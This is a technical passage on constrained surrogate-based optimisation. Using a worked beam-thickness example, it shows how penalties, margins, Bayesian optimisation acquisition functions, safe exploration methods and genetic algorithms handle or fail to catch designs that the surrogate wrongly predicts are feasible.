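This argument covers only penalties based on the predicted violation. Other penalties can still be positive at a false feasible design. Examples are a penalty on distance from the training data and the KL penalty, which discourages a language model from moving away from its original behaviour during tuning.

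### The beam with a penalty

In the beam example, the surrogate predicts ĝ = 0.9 − t, except in the pocket between 0.20 and 0.25, where it predicts −0.1. Below 0.9 and outside the pocket, the linear penalty gives

F(t) = t + λ(0.9 − t).

Below 0.90, thinning the beam by another 0.01 lowers the cost by 0.01 and adds 0.01λ in penalty. If λ is above 1, this isn't worthwhile, and the nearby false optimum stays at 0.90 however large λ becomes.

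This is an example of a general 1979 result by Han and Mangasarian, which *Network Cascade Vulnerability using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses to justify its penalty. Under mild conditions, a linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best cost falls as the constraint is loosened. "Exact" means that local solutions of the constrained problem are also local solutions of the penalised one. The multiplier for the beam is 1, and the penalty is exact for the surrogate's constraint. With the true constraint, the same penalty would stop the search at 1.00.

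The quadratic penalty gives

F(t) = t + λ(0.9 − t)².

The slope of the penalised objective is 1 − 2λ(0.9 − t), which is zero at t = 0.9 − 1/(2λ). The search always stops slightly beyond the predicted boundary, because a very small violation adds almost no penalty. At λ = 5 it stops at 0.80, where the true violation is 0.2, with 0.1 coming from the surrogate's bias and 0.1 from the penalty. At λ = 50 it stops at 0.89, and the penalty's share has fallen to 0.01 while the surrogate's share is still 0.1.

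| Penalty | λ | Nearby false optimum | Score just above the pocket | Score at t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 50 | 0.90 | 32.8 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 5 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 50 | 0.89 | 21.4 | 0.20 |

Raising λ increases the penalty around the pocket, which can keep some searches out. A search that starts with a thick beam and moves in small steps would have to accept worse scores to reach the pocket, so it stops at the nearby false optimum instead. A search that makes large jumps can skip the penalised designs and land in the pocket, where it finds a beam with a score of 0.20, the lowest on the surrogate.

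Very small weights don't help either. If the linear weight is below about 0.22, the lowest score is at t = 0, meaning there is no beam. Raising the weight past that value moves the surrogate's optimum into the pocket.

The augmented Lagrangian also fails if it runs entirely on the frozen surrogate. With Gramacy and colleagues' initial settings of ν = 0 and ρ = 1/2, a perfect optimiser chooses t = 0.20, where the predicted constraint is satisfied, so ν stays at zero and the next round returns the same beam. A local search that starts from a thick beam stops at 0.40 in the first round, and the update raises ν to 1. This lowers the pocket's score from 0.20 to 0.10, because the predicted slack of 0.1 now counts in its favour. Gramacy and colleagues avoid this problem by updating the multipliers with simulated constraint values and adding the simulations to the surrogate's training data.

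### What a margin does to the two false optima

A margin m changes the requirement to ĝ(t) + m ≤ 0. The nearby false optimum moves to 0.9 + m if the optimiser enforces the constraint strictly or uses a linear penalty with λ above 1. A margin of 0.05 gives a beam of 0.95, which is still unsafe, and a margin of 0.1 gives the true optimum.

Beams in the pocket can still satisfy the constraint until the margin m exceeds 0.1, the slack that the surrogate predicts there. At exactly 0.1, a perfect optimiser still returns the beam of 0.20. With a slightly larger margin, a strict rule such as the death penalty rejects every beam in the pocket.

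At t = 0.20 the surrogate is wrong by 0.9, but a margin of just over 0.1 is enough because the margin only has to exceed the predicted slack, whatever the size of the error. A small error can also need a large margin. If the surrogate had predicted −0.5 in the pocket, removing the pocket would take a margin above 0.5, and the engineer would end up with a beam more than 40% thicker than necessary.

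With a penalty instead of strict rejection, the weight λ can remove a false feasible design, but only once a margin has turned it into a predicted violation. Under a linear penalty, a margin of 0.11 gives the beam in the pocket a predicted violation of only 0.01 and a score of 0.20 + 0.01λ. The best beam outside the pocket scores 1.01, so λ has to be above 81 to make the beam in the pocket the worse of the two. With a margin of 0.2, a λ above 9 is enough. A quadratic penalty with the smaller margin would need a λ of about 8,100.

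Some methods adjust the margin using infill results. In *Solving the G-problems in less than 500 iterations*, Bagheri, Konen and colleagues (2015) add a small margin to every predicted constraint, double it when enough recent infill designs prove infeasible, and halve it when enough prove feasible. They cap it at 1% of the search space's shortest side. For the beam, that would be 0.02, too little to fix either false optimum. A method like this has to rely on retraining the surrogate to correct larger errors.

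### One surrogate or several

The calculations so far follow the fit-then-penalise approach, which trains separate surrogates for the objective and the constraints and computes the penalty from their predictions. *Data-Driven Differential Evolution in Tire Industry Extrusion* (2025) applies this approach to tyre making. If its constraint surrogate predicts that a setup violates the quality limit by g, the method multiplies the predicted objective by 5(g + 1)^(g + 1). Even the smallest predicted violation makes the score five times worse, but a setup gets no quality penalty if the surrogate wrongly predicts that it meets the limit.

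Alternatively, the engineer can add penalties to the simulator's results and train one surrogate on the totals. This needs only one model however many constraints there are, and any unconstrained optimiser can use it. The penalties are based on true violations, so an unsafe design that has been through the simulator gets a bad score. However, the surrogate can still misjudge designs that lie between the simulated ones.

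Suppose the engineer simulates the beam at thicknesses of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and applies a linear penalty with λ = 50. The totals are 50, 25.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so the true curve falls steeply to a sharp corner at t = 1. Standard Gaussian process and radial basis function models assume a smooth function, so they fit such corners poorly.

The simplest polynomial that passes through all five points has degree four. Its lowest point is at about t = 1.22, where it predicts a total of −1.5, although no beam can have a negative cost. At t = 0.95, on the unsafe side, it predicts 2.3 instead of the true 3.45. The fit spreads the penalty across the boundary, so it underestimates the total for slightly unsafe beams and puts the optimum in the wrong place. Lowering the weight to λ = 5 moves the lowest point to 1.13, so a larger weight makes the distortion worse.

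The engineer could instead fit g on its own. Its five values lie on a straight line, which the same kind of polynomial reproduces exactly, and adding the linear penalty afterwards puts the optimum at 1.00. Real constraints are rarely that simple, but they are often smoother than the penalised total. In this example the wrong optimum happens to be safe, and simulating it would begin to correct the fit, though that would take another simulator run.

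Gramacy and colleagues raise the same objections to fitting a single model to the whole augmented Lagrangian. The squared term grows quickly away from the boundary, the switch to zero leaves a kink there, and the model has to learn a relationship between cost and constraints that the engineer already knows. They report that separate models consistently did better, but don't give figures for the combined one.

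Separate models don't always avoid the kink. Gramacy and colleagues' main application is the pumping of contaminated groundwater near Billings, Montana, where the constraint is on the amount of contaminant that escapes. The simulator never returns a negative value for this amount, so its output is flat throughout the safe region and bends exactly at the boundary.

Steep slopes can make a surrogate fit poorly even when the function has no corner. Bagheri and colleagues fitted a radial basis function model to e^(x²), which stays below 3 between −1 and 1 but exceeds 8,000 at x = 3, and the fitted curve oscillated. Fitting a logarithm of the values and then converting back gave a much better result, but the same transformation made the fit worse for functions with gentle slopes.

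Abouhussein, Islam and Peet (2021) measured how much a large, abrupt penalty hinders optimisation in *A Constraint Handling Approach with Guaranteed Feasibility for Surrogate Based Optimization*. They gave every infeasible design a score of one million and trained a Gaussian process on the results. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley, the average error was still 8.24 after 99 evaluations. A version that discarded infeasible candidates before evaluating them reduced the error to 0.00003 in 32 evaluations. On a bumpier function, both versions reached similar accuracy, but the penalised one needed about twice as many evaluations. The constraints in these tests were formulas that were quick to compute, so the comparison doesn't show how well the filter would work with a learned constraint.

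The same penalty of one million did much less damage to a plain genetic algorithm, which solved the Rosenbrock problem accurately in about 1,900 evaluations. A genetic algorithm can work by comparing scores alone, so it is hardly affected by whether a bad design scores a thousand or a million, while a surrogate fitted to the scores is affected a great deal.

Chugh and colleagues found a similar effect on problems with three to ten objectives, where the goal is to find a range of good compromises. Surrogates trained with a large static penalty did worse than surrogates trained only on feasible designs in all 12 comparisons, and in three of them the search found no feasible design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the feasible-only version started with feasible designs that a separate search had found using the quick-to-compute constraint formulas. Still, the type of penalty mattered.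 On one three-objective problem, the average distance from the best possible compromises was 0.59 with the static penalty, 0.33 with the adaptive one and 0.21 with feasible-only training. A penalty modelled on Deb's rule, which has no weight to tune, gave 0.64.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of handling constraints, using the same pretrained network as the surrogate. One version used only penalised totals. The other predicted the objective and each constraint separately and favoured designs with a high probability of feasibility. Over fifteen test problems, the version with separate predictions gave the best overall results of all the methods they tried.

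A single surrogate can also be trained without having to fit the sharp jump that a penalty creates in the data. *Constraint-Aware Discrete Black-Box Optimization Using Tensor Decomposition* (2026) adds the penalty to the training loss instead. If the model predicts a value ŷ below a threshold τ for a design known to be infeasible, the loss increases by τ − ŷ. Predictions above τ incur no penalty, so the model doesn't have to match an arbitrary large number. The method can only penalise regions that the engineer already knows are infeasible, so it misses false feasible designs that haven't been discovered.

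### Simulations that return nothing

Sometimes a simulation crashes or fails to converge, so there is no violation to measure. Researchers call this a hidden constraint. Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints*, cite failure rates of up to 60% for a wing and up to 82% for an airfoil. An optimiser that only ranks designs can treat a crash as an infinitely bad score, but a surrogate can't be trained on infinity or on a missing value. Bussemaker and colleagues compare three ways to deal with this:

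- Rejection leaves failed designs out of the training data. The surrogate then has no record of the failures, and the optimiser may propose the same kind of design again and again. WingBench's learned aerodynamic model has a similar blind spot.
- Replacement fills in a value for each failed design, based on the designs that worked. The value may come from one or more neighbours or from a pessimistic prediction ŷ + αŝ, where ŷ is a Gaussian process's prediction for the failed design and ŝ is its uncertainty.
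- Prediction trains an extra model to estimate the probability that a design will run successfully. The optimiser then considers only designs above some minimum probability, or scales down the appeal of risky ones.

They tested these strategies with Bayesian optimisation on 18 problems, 17 of which had failures. Each run evaluated 50 designs after an initial sample, and they repeated each run 16 times. Their main measure was regret, the distance from the best known result summed over the run. The table shows the average changes relative to rejection, with a minimum success probability of 50% for the prediction strategies.

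| Strategy | Regret | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict with a random forest | −44% | −61% |
| Predict with a mixed-discrete Gaussian process | −38% | −62% |
| Predict with a Gaussian process classifier | −37% | −58% |
| Predict with radial basis functions | −35% | −61% |
| Replace with the mean of the five nearest | −35% | −23% |
| Replace with a pessimistic prediction (α = 1) | −33% | −48% |
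| Predict with a variational Gaussian process | −32% | −60% |
| Replace with the worst of the five nearest | −30% | −43% |
| Replace with a more pessimistic prediction (α = 2) | −30% | −53% |
| Predict from the nearest neighbours | −27% | −39% |
| Replace with the nearest value | −13% | −15% |
| Replace with the worst value found anywhere | −9% | −61% |

The random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, was in the top-ranked group on 78% of the problems. Filling in the worst value found anywhere avoided failures as well as the random forest did, but reduced regret by only 9%, probably because it creates the same sort of cliff as a large penalty and so worsens the surrogate's fit near the edge of the failed region. Training a separate model for failures avoids distorting the surrogate for the objective.

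Avoiding more failures didn't always lead to better designs. In a second round on eight of the problems, the random forest placed in the top two ranks on all eight when the minimum success probability was 25%, but on only three when it was 90%. The stricter setting kept the search away from designs near the failed region, some of which were good. Bussemaker and colleagues recommend 25%, which means accepting that some simulations will crash.

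They then used that setting on a jet engine problem in which about half of randomly chosen designs fail. They report that no Bayesian optimiser had previously solved it. With either of the two best predictors, the search found the best known design within 300 evaluations, whereas a genetic algorithm had used 3,250.

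## Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation runs true evaluations one at a time or in small batches and refits the surrogate after each. When choosing the next design, it favours uncertainty as well as high predicted quality, so it often picks designs that turn out to be infeasible. In simulation, a bad pick uses up one run and improves the surrogate, but in a physical test it can break a machine or hurt someone.

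### One full cycle

The engineer simulates a few designs, then fits one Gaussian process to the objective and one to each constraint. In each model, a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the results of two designs are related. It is largest when the designs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, over a distance called the length-scale.

Let X be the simulated designs, y their results (measured from the average) and K the table of kernel values between every pair of them. The prediction for a new design x and the variance of that prediction are

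μ(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the known results. If one design has been simulated, the starting variance is 1 and the correlation between that design and a new one is 0.8, then the prediction for the new design is 0.8 times the known result, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At the simulated design, the standard deviation is zero.

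The second formula doesn't include the results y, so with a fixed kernel the variance depends only on which inputs were simulated. A surprising result can raise the variance only if the engineer re-estimates the kernel from the data.

An acquisition function then turns the predictions into a score for each candidate. The most common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best value found so far, f_min, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, gives it as

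EI(x) = σ(x) [uΦ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (f_min − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u. Suppose the model predicts that design A will beat the current best by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that design B will fall short of the current best by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is 0.50 for A and 0.57 for B, so the method simulates B.

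In 1998, Matthias Schonlau, William Welch and Donald Jones added constraints by multiplying this score by the probability that the design is feasible:

score(x) = EI(x) × Φ(−μ₁(x)/σ₁(x)) × Φ(−μ₂(x)/σ₂(x)) × …

There is one factor for each constraint, where μⱼ and σⱼ are that constraint's prediction and standard deviation. The term f_min is now the best value among feasible designs. If no feasible design has been found yet, some versions maximise the probability of feasibility alone until one appears. The engineer simulates the design with the highest score, adds the result to the data, refits the Gaussian processes and repeats until the budget runs out.

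### Three evaluations of the beam

The surrogate in the beam example has no uncertainty attached, so suppose that its standard deviation is 0.2 at every thickness. Suppose also that the thinnest beam the engineer knows to be safe has a thickness of 1.5. The cost is known exactly, so the expected improvement is just 1.5 − t, and the score is

(1.5 − t) × Φ(−ĝ(t)/0.2).

In the pocket at t = 0.20, the improvement is 1.3 and the probability of feasibility is Φ(0.5), or 0.69, which gives a score of 0.90. The best score outside the pocket is 0.35. The optimiser therefore uses its first true evaluation on a beam that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be feasible. The result is g = 0.8, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the predicted −0.1.

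| Evaluation | Thickness | Predicted ĝ | True g | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.1 | 0.8 | the pocket disappears |
| 2 | 1.03 | −0.13 | −0.03 | ĝ rises by 0.1, and its standard deviation falls to 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | the search has found the true optimum |

The refits in the table are assumed, as in the first beam example. In that example, infill at the surrogate's predicted optimum put the second test at 0.90. Here the second test is at 1.03, because a beam on the predicted boundary has only a 50% chance of being feasible and a little extra thickness raises that chance quickly.

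A more accurate estimate of the uncertainty would not have prevented the first test. If the standard deviation in the pocket were 0.9, as large as the actual error, the score there would be 0.71, still twice that of any other beam. With a single constraint, the surrogate gives any design it predicts is feasible at least a one-half probability of being feasible, however uncertain the prediction. A false feasible design will therefore rank near the top if its cost is low enough.

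In simulation this is a reasonable use of the budget, because one run removes the surrogate's worst error and the search does not return to that region. A workshop that tested the same design physically would be building and loading a beam one fifth as thick as it should be.

### Close to an active constraint

The probability of feasibility lowers scores near the best designs, which usually have active constraints. On a correctly predicted boundary, each active constraint contributes a factor of one half, so *a* active constraints multiply the score by (½)ᵃ. *Self-adjusting surrogate-assisted optimization techniques for expensive constrained black box problems* (Bagheri, 2020) shows this effect on a problem whose feasible region ends in a triangular tip, with the optimum at the point. The 1998 method finished further from the optimum when the tip was sharper, because its score was highest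 some way inside the region.

Bagheri's alternative, SOCU, doubles each probability and caps it at 1 to avoid penalising designs on the predicted boundary. But as the search approached the optimum, this change sometimes moved the highest score into the infeasible region, and the method kept proposing infeasible designs.

To see why, suppose the beam's surrogate is now correct (ĝ = 1 − t), its standard deviation is 0.02 and the best known beam has a thickness of 1.01. A beam of 1.00 offers an improvement of 0.01. A beam of 0.99 offers twice that, and its doubled probability is still 0.62, so it scores higher although it is unsafe. This happens whenever the best known beam is within about 1.25 standard deviations of the boundary. To correct this, Bagheri adds a constant to f_min, which makes the extra improvement from crossing the boundary relatively smaller.

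With that correction, SOCU solved more than 75% of a set of small test problems within 100 evaluations, about ten percentage points more than without it. It did better than the 1998 method but usually slightly worse than SACOBRA, which uses radial basis functions and no expected improvement. Yu and colleagues also tried the doubled probability without the correction to f_min. The share of runs that found a feasible design fell from 86% to 78% on a ten-variable problem and rose from 80% to 82% on a heat exchanger.

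*A Framework for Nonlinearly-Constrained Gradient-Enhanced Local Bayesian Optimization* (Marchildon and Zingg, 2025) examined how precisely Bayesian optimisation can locate a constrained optimum. It paired two acquisition functions, expected improvement and "upper confidence", with two ways of handling constraints, a quadratic penalty on the predicted violation and the probability of feasibility. Upper confidence scores a design by its predicted value minus a chosen number of standard deviations. The target was to reduce a combined measure of the objective and constraint violation, which is zero at the optimum, to below 0.00001.

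On a bowl-shaped objective with one active constraint, combining the penalty with the upper confidence bound worked best. Combining it with expected improvement got below 0.001 in only one run. Both combinations that used the probability of feasibility either stalled or needed far more evaluations. All four combinations did poorly with an equality constraint.

Marchildon and Zingg attribute the failures of expected improvement to too much exploration. They saw the same pattern when they kept the penalty and restricted the search to designs with acceptable predicted violations. With 20 variables, none of the five runs with expected improvement got below 0.0001, while upper confidence with no weight on uncertainty did well. Exploration was of little use because these were local searches on problems with a single minimum, and the simulator also supplied gradients. On a surface with many local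 minima, a search that ignored uncertainty could easily settle in one that isn't the best.

### Penalties inside the acquisition function

A penalty can also enter the acquisition function as a random quantity. In *Trust Region Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Penalized Constraint Handling*, Chowdhury, Sen and Pradhan (2026) add a large amount M to the cost for every broken constraint. If pⱼ is the predicted probability of breaking constraint j, the penalised cost has

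mean = μ_f + M Σ pⱼ

variance = σ_f² + M² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

and they put these into the usual formula for expected improvement. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which a penalty of either 0 or M does not have. Take a design whose cost is known to equal the current best and which has a 16% chance of breaking its one constraint. It can't improve on the current best, yet the formula gives it an expected improvement of about 0.08M. When M is very large, the search therefore favours designs with a moderate risk of being infeasible and pays little attention to cost.

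This approach still models the objective and the constraints separately. Fitting one Gaussian process to the penalised total, which has steep slopes, can do much worse. Yu and colleagues compared a single penalised model with expected improvement times the probability of feasibility, running each method 50 times on each test problem with 200 evaluations per run. On the ten-variable problem, the single model found a feasible design in 32% of runs and the other method in 86%. On the heat exchanger, the figures were 2% and 80%. On most of the other problems, both methods found a feasible design in every run.

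### Many variables and many constraints

Gaussian processes learn less from each simulation as the number of variables grows. If a moderate change in one variable reduces the correlation between two designs to 0.8, the same change in two variables reduces it to 0.64, and in twenty variables to 0.01. A simulated design then provides almost no information about its neighbours, so the model's predictions return to its starting guess nearly everywhere, and the estimated probability of feasibility is nearly the same across untested regions.

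Trust-region methods search only part of the space at a time. SCBO, published by David Eriksson and Matthias Poloczek in 2021, keeps a box around the best feasible design tested so far, or around the design that violates the constraints least if none is feasible. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures. SCBO chooses each new design inside the box by Thompson sampling. It draws one random function, consistent with the data, from each Gaussian process, and picks the candidate with the best sampled objective value among those that satisfy the sampled constraints.

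A box centred on a tested design can also keep the search out of a distant pocket. For example, a box extending 0.3 either side of the beam of 1.5 would stop the search from jumping to 0.20.

*Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (Ascia, Raponi and colleagues, 2025) changed how the box is placed. Its method, FuRBO, scatters points called inspectors in a ball around the best design tested so far. It uses the surrogates to rank them, with predicted-feasible points first, and draws the smallest box that contains the top 10%. The box can therefore move towards a predicted feasible region before any simulation has found a feasible design.

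A comparison of FuRBO with SCBO covered nine functions at six levels of constraint, in 2, 10 and 40 dimensions, with 30 runs per combination. Each run had a budget of 30 true evaluations per dimension, or 1,200 in 40 dimensions. In ten dimensions, the two methods did about equally well with one to three constraints, but FuRBO reached better designs, and reached them faster, with 17 or more. In 40 dimensions with 39 constraints, FuRBO found feasible designs on nearly every function while SCBO consistently failed, and both methods failed with 69 and 189 constraints.

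The hardest ten-dimensional problems have 54 constraints, 36 of them active at the optimum. If the predictions were exactly right, the probability-of-feasibility factor at the optimum would be (½)³⁶, about one in 70 billion. Ascia and colleagues tested expected improvement with this factor only on three ten-dimensional problems of medium difficulty. On one of them, it reached good designs faster than any other method, but FuRBO finished with a better design.

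Chowdhury and colleagues combined their penalty with a trust region and compared the result with FuRBO and SCBO on three 20-variable functions, averaging 30 runs of each. On the Ackley function, whose minimum is zero, their method scored 0.0085, FuRBO 4.4 and SCBO 7.4. On the Rastrigin function, the scores were 47, 174 and 292, in the same order.

Those margins need some caution. On the third function, Lévy, they report an average of 0.0071, but no design that satisfies the constraint as printed can score below 1.25. Either the printed problem differs from the one they ran or the designs violated the constraint. They also describe FuRBO's trust region as a sphere, whereas Ascia and colleagues use a box, so they may have tested a different version of FuRBO. The differences were much smaller on four investment portfolio problems, where their method tied with FuRBO on one and reduced the average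 loss in the worst cases by 3% to 6% on the others.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

All these methods rely on the Gaussian process's estimate of its own error, which can be far too small. Jones gives an extreme example in which the true function is a sine wave and every initial simulation falls on a crest. All the results are the same, so the fitted model is a flat line with zero variance. The expected improvement is then zero everywhere, and the search stops without sampling a trough.

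In a milder example, Jones used a one-dimensional function whose first few samples made it look smooth and almost quadratic. One method searched for the lowest value of the prediction minus five standard deviations. Despite this seemingly cautious margin, the bound in the region containing the true minimum stayed above the best value already found, and the search never returned there. Expected improvement found the minimum, but only after searching almost exhaustively around the wrong valley.

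Jones blames estimating the kernel from the data and treating the estimate as correct. One remedy is to search for several sizes of improvement at once, from tiny to very large, because the large targets push the search into unexplored regions. This version reached the right valley after 10 evaluations. Another remedy is to suppose that the optimum lies at some untested point and ask how plausible a curve through that point and the data would be, refitting the kernel for each supposed location. This took 15 evaluations, but it can also handle samples as misleading as those from the sine wave.

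A wrong length-scale in a constraint model also affects safety. If the length-scale is too long, a few safe results lead the model to predict with high confidence that a wide area is safe, including any narrow unsafe band between them. If it is too short, each failure has too little effect on predictions for nearby points. With a length-scale of 0.01 and a standard Gaussian kernel, the failed test at t = 0.20 would barely change the prediction at t = 0.25, and the search would probably test the pocket again.

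A search can also fail numerically, because as it converges it places designs very close together, which makes K hard to invert. Every run of Bagheri's method on one test problem crashed for this reason until Bagheri added a small noise term to the model. With that term, the surrogate no longer passed exactly through the simulated results.

### Testing only designs believed to be safe

In some experiments, even one unsafe test is unacceptable because it could hurt a patient or damage a robot. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed the SafeOpt algorithm for such cases in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt requires every tested design to be safe with high probability, whereas ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation aims only for a safe final answer. Sui and colleagues tried it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, and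 Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) adapted it for tuning robots in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*.

SafeOpt starts from at least one design the engineer knows is safe. It computes a cautious bound on the constraint for every other design and allows a test only if that bound satisfies the constraint. From the allowed designs, it selects those that might be the best and those whose results might show that more designs are safe, then tests the most uncertain of them.

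For the beam, a simple rule of this kind might require the prediction plus two standard deviations to be below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound in the pocket is −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the rule rejects those beams and allows only thicknesses of at least 1.3. Testing the allowed beams would reduce the uncertainty and allow thinner ones. But if the model's standard deviation were 0.04, the bound in the pocket would be −0.02, and the rule would accept a beam that is far from safe.

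SafeOpt's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that make the bound valid:

- The starting designs really are safe.
- The measurement noise is limited in a known way.
- The safety function can't change faster than a known rate, called its Lipschitz constant.
- The function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough it is relative to the chosen kernel, is below a known limit.

The guarantee also covers only designs the search can reach through safe tests. If unsafe designs separate the starting point from a better safe region, SafeOpt may never reach that region.

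The limit on the RKHS norm is the hardest assumption to justify. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit set too high makes the search too cautious, while one set too low can permit unsafe tests. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive a valid limit from what they normally know about a system, and experiments with invalid limits produced significant safety violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that practical versions of the algorithm usually replace the theoretical bounds with rules of thumb, so the safety guarantee no longer holds.

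That last work proposes LoSBO, which needs only a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a noiseless test of the beam at 1.5 gives g = −0.5. If the engineer assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that g changes by at most 1 per unit of thickness, every beam down to 1.0 must be safe. This is the true rate. Assuming a rate of 2 guarantees safety only down to 1.25, and the engineer needs further tests to go lower. Assuming a rate of 0.5 would lead the engineer to treat beams as thin as 0.5 as safe, although the required thickness is 1.0.

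*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. It instead uses a deliberately high estimate of the norm, computed from the data, and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. Any such proof still needs assumptions about how the unknown function behaves between the tested points.

### Untested answers and frozen surrogates

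Infill protects the final design only if someone tests that design. SCBO returns the best feasible design it has evaluated, so with a noiseless simulator it can't return a false feasible design. Some methods instead return the optimum predicted by the final surrogate, which may be an untested design. If the beam search stopped after its first evaluation, the surrogate's predicted optimum would be 0.90, which is unsafe. The best tested beam would still be 1.5, which is heavy but safe.

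If the surrogate is frozen, the cycle loses the step that corrects errors. An engineer can still run Bayesian optimisation by fitting a Gaussian process to the frozen surrogate's outputs and treating each output as a true result. When the search tries t = 0.20, the surrogate returns −0.1 again, and the search records a feasible beam with a cost of 0.20. More evaluations only reduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty about that answer. Bayesian optimisation then protects against false feasible designs no better than any other global search of the surrogate.

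Bayesian optimisation is also a slow way to search a surrogate that returns predictions immediately. In Yu and colleagues' tests, choosing 200 designs by expected improvement and probability of feasibility took nearly 11 minutes on average, and up to 1.8 hours on the heat exchanger. That delay is small when each simulation takes hours, but a frozen surrogate can evaluate thousands of designs in the same time.

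## Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Genetic algorithms and particle swarms can make full use of a fast surrogate because they improve a whole population of designs over many rounds. Their standard forms ignore the surrogate's uncertainty, so they treat a design with a falsely good score as a good one. That design then affects the rest of the population, because a genetic algorithm copies it and a swarm moves towards it.

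### How one false design multiplies

A genetic algorithm starts with random designs and gives each one a score, which on a surrogate is usually the predicted cost plus any penalty. It then repeats a cycle called a generation:

1. Selection picks the parents, favouring designs with better scores. In a binary tournament, the algorithm draws two designs at random and keeps the better one.
2. Crossover combines two parents into a child, either by taking some variables from each or by blending their values.
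3. Mutation makes small random changes to some of the children.
4. Elitism copies the best design, or the best few, into the next generation unchanged.

Suppose a population of 20 beams includes one in the pocket, with a thickness of 0.22. If the penalty is linear with a weight above 1, no beam outside the pocket can score better than 0.90, so the beam in the pocket wins every tournament it enters. A tournament includes it with probability 1 − (19/20)², or 9.75%, so it wins about two in 20.

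A beam has only one variable, its thickness, so a crossover that takes variables from each parent gives the child one parent's thickness. Without mutation, if a share p of the population is in the pocket, the share in the next generation averages 2p − p².

| Generation | Share of beams in the pocket |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 96% |

Chance matters most at the start, when the original beam has a 13% probability of missing all 20 tournaments and disappearing. Elitism removes that risk by always keeping the best design. Mutation moves some of the copies out of the pocket, where they receive a penalty and soon drop out. It also makes some copies thinner, and thinner beams score better within the pocket, so the population's thickness drifts down to 0.20. By then the algorithm uses most of its evaluations to refine an unsafe beam.

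A crossover that blends values can prevent this takeover. The average of 0.20 and 1.40 is 0.80, which the surrogate correctly predicts is infeasible, so most of the false beam's early children drop out. The search still returns the false beam, because elitism keeps it in every generation and it has the best score at the end.

Crossover can also combine two feasible designs into an infeasible one that the surrogate predicts is feasible. Suppose a frame with two struts is strong enough unless both are thin. One parent has a thick left strut and a thin right one, and the other parent has the reverse. A child can inherit the thin strut from each. If the training data contain few frames with two thin struts, the surrogate may wrongly predict that the child is strong enough.

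Feasibility-first ranking doesn't prevent any of this, since it relies on the same predictions. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello add that this ranking can make a population converge too early even when the constraint values are correct.

### How likely a search is to find the pocket

The pocket covers 2.5% of the range of thicknesses. The chance that at least one of N random starting beams lands in it is 1 − 0.975ᴺ, which is about 40% for 20 beams and 92% for 100. A larger starting population normally reduces the risk of missing the best design, but here it also makes the search more likely to find the false optimum.

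Random sampling is much less likely to find a pocket when there are more variables. If a pocket covers 2.5% of the range of each of two variables, it fills one part in 1,600 of the design space, and 100 random designs have a 6% chance of hitting it. With three variables, it fills one part in 64,000. With thirteen, as in the tailgate problem, random sampling would almost certainly never find it.

However, some surrogate errors are less compact. If a bad prediction depends on only one of the thirteen variables, the affected region still takes up 2.5% of the space. The region with little data also grows with the number of variables. If a surrogate is reliable only when every variable is in the middle 90% of its range, it is reliable for 90% of designs with one variable, but for only about a quarter with thirteen.

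After the first generation, the search follows improving scores instead of sampling at random, so its chance of reaching a false optimum depends on how much of the space slopes towards it. No slope leads into the beam's pocket, so a search can only land there by luck. If a false optimum lies at the bottom of a wide valley, the search can reach it from far away.

### Searching with a moving distribution

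Evolution strategies are relatives of genetic algorithms that rely mainly on mutation. Each child is a parent plus a random step,

child = parent + σz,

where z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ is a step size that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. In a (3, 12) strategy, three parents produce twelve children, and the best three children replace the parents even if the parents were better. In a (3 + 12) strategy, parents and children compete for the three places, which makes it elitist.

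CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns the shape of the steps. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2014) explains that a full covariance matrix lets the mutations reflect dependencies between variables. If thickening one part while thinning another has worked recently, the algorithm tries more steps of that kind. Most versions of CMA-ES centre the next generation on a weighted average of the best children. Natural evolution strategies optimise the distribution from which the children are drawn, moving it in the direction that improves its average score.

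A method that minimises the average score of its candidates can pass over a narrow pocket. Suppose the candidate beams follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the linear penalty has a weight of 5. If the distribution is centred on the pocket, only 20% of the beams land inside. The rest score around 3.6, which brings the average to about 2.9. Centring the distribution on 0.98 gives an average of 1.04, so the method moves there. An elitist method compares individual beams instead, so it keeps the one that scores 0.20.

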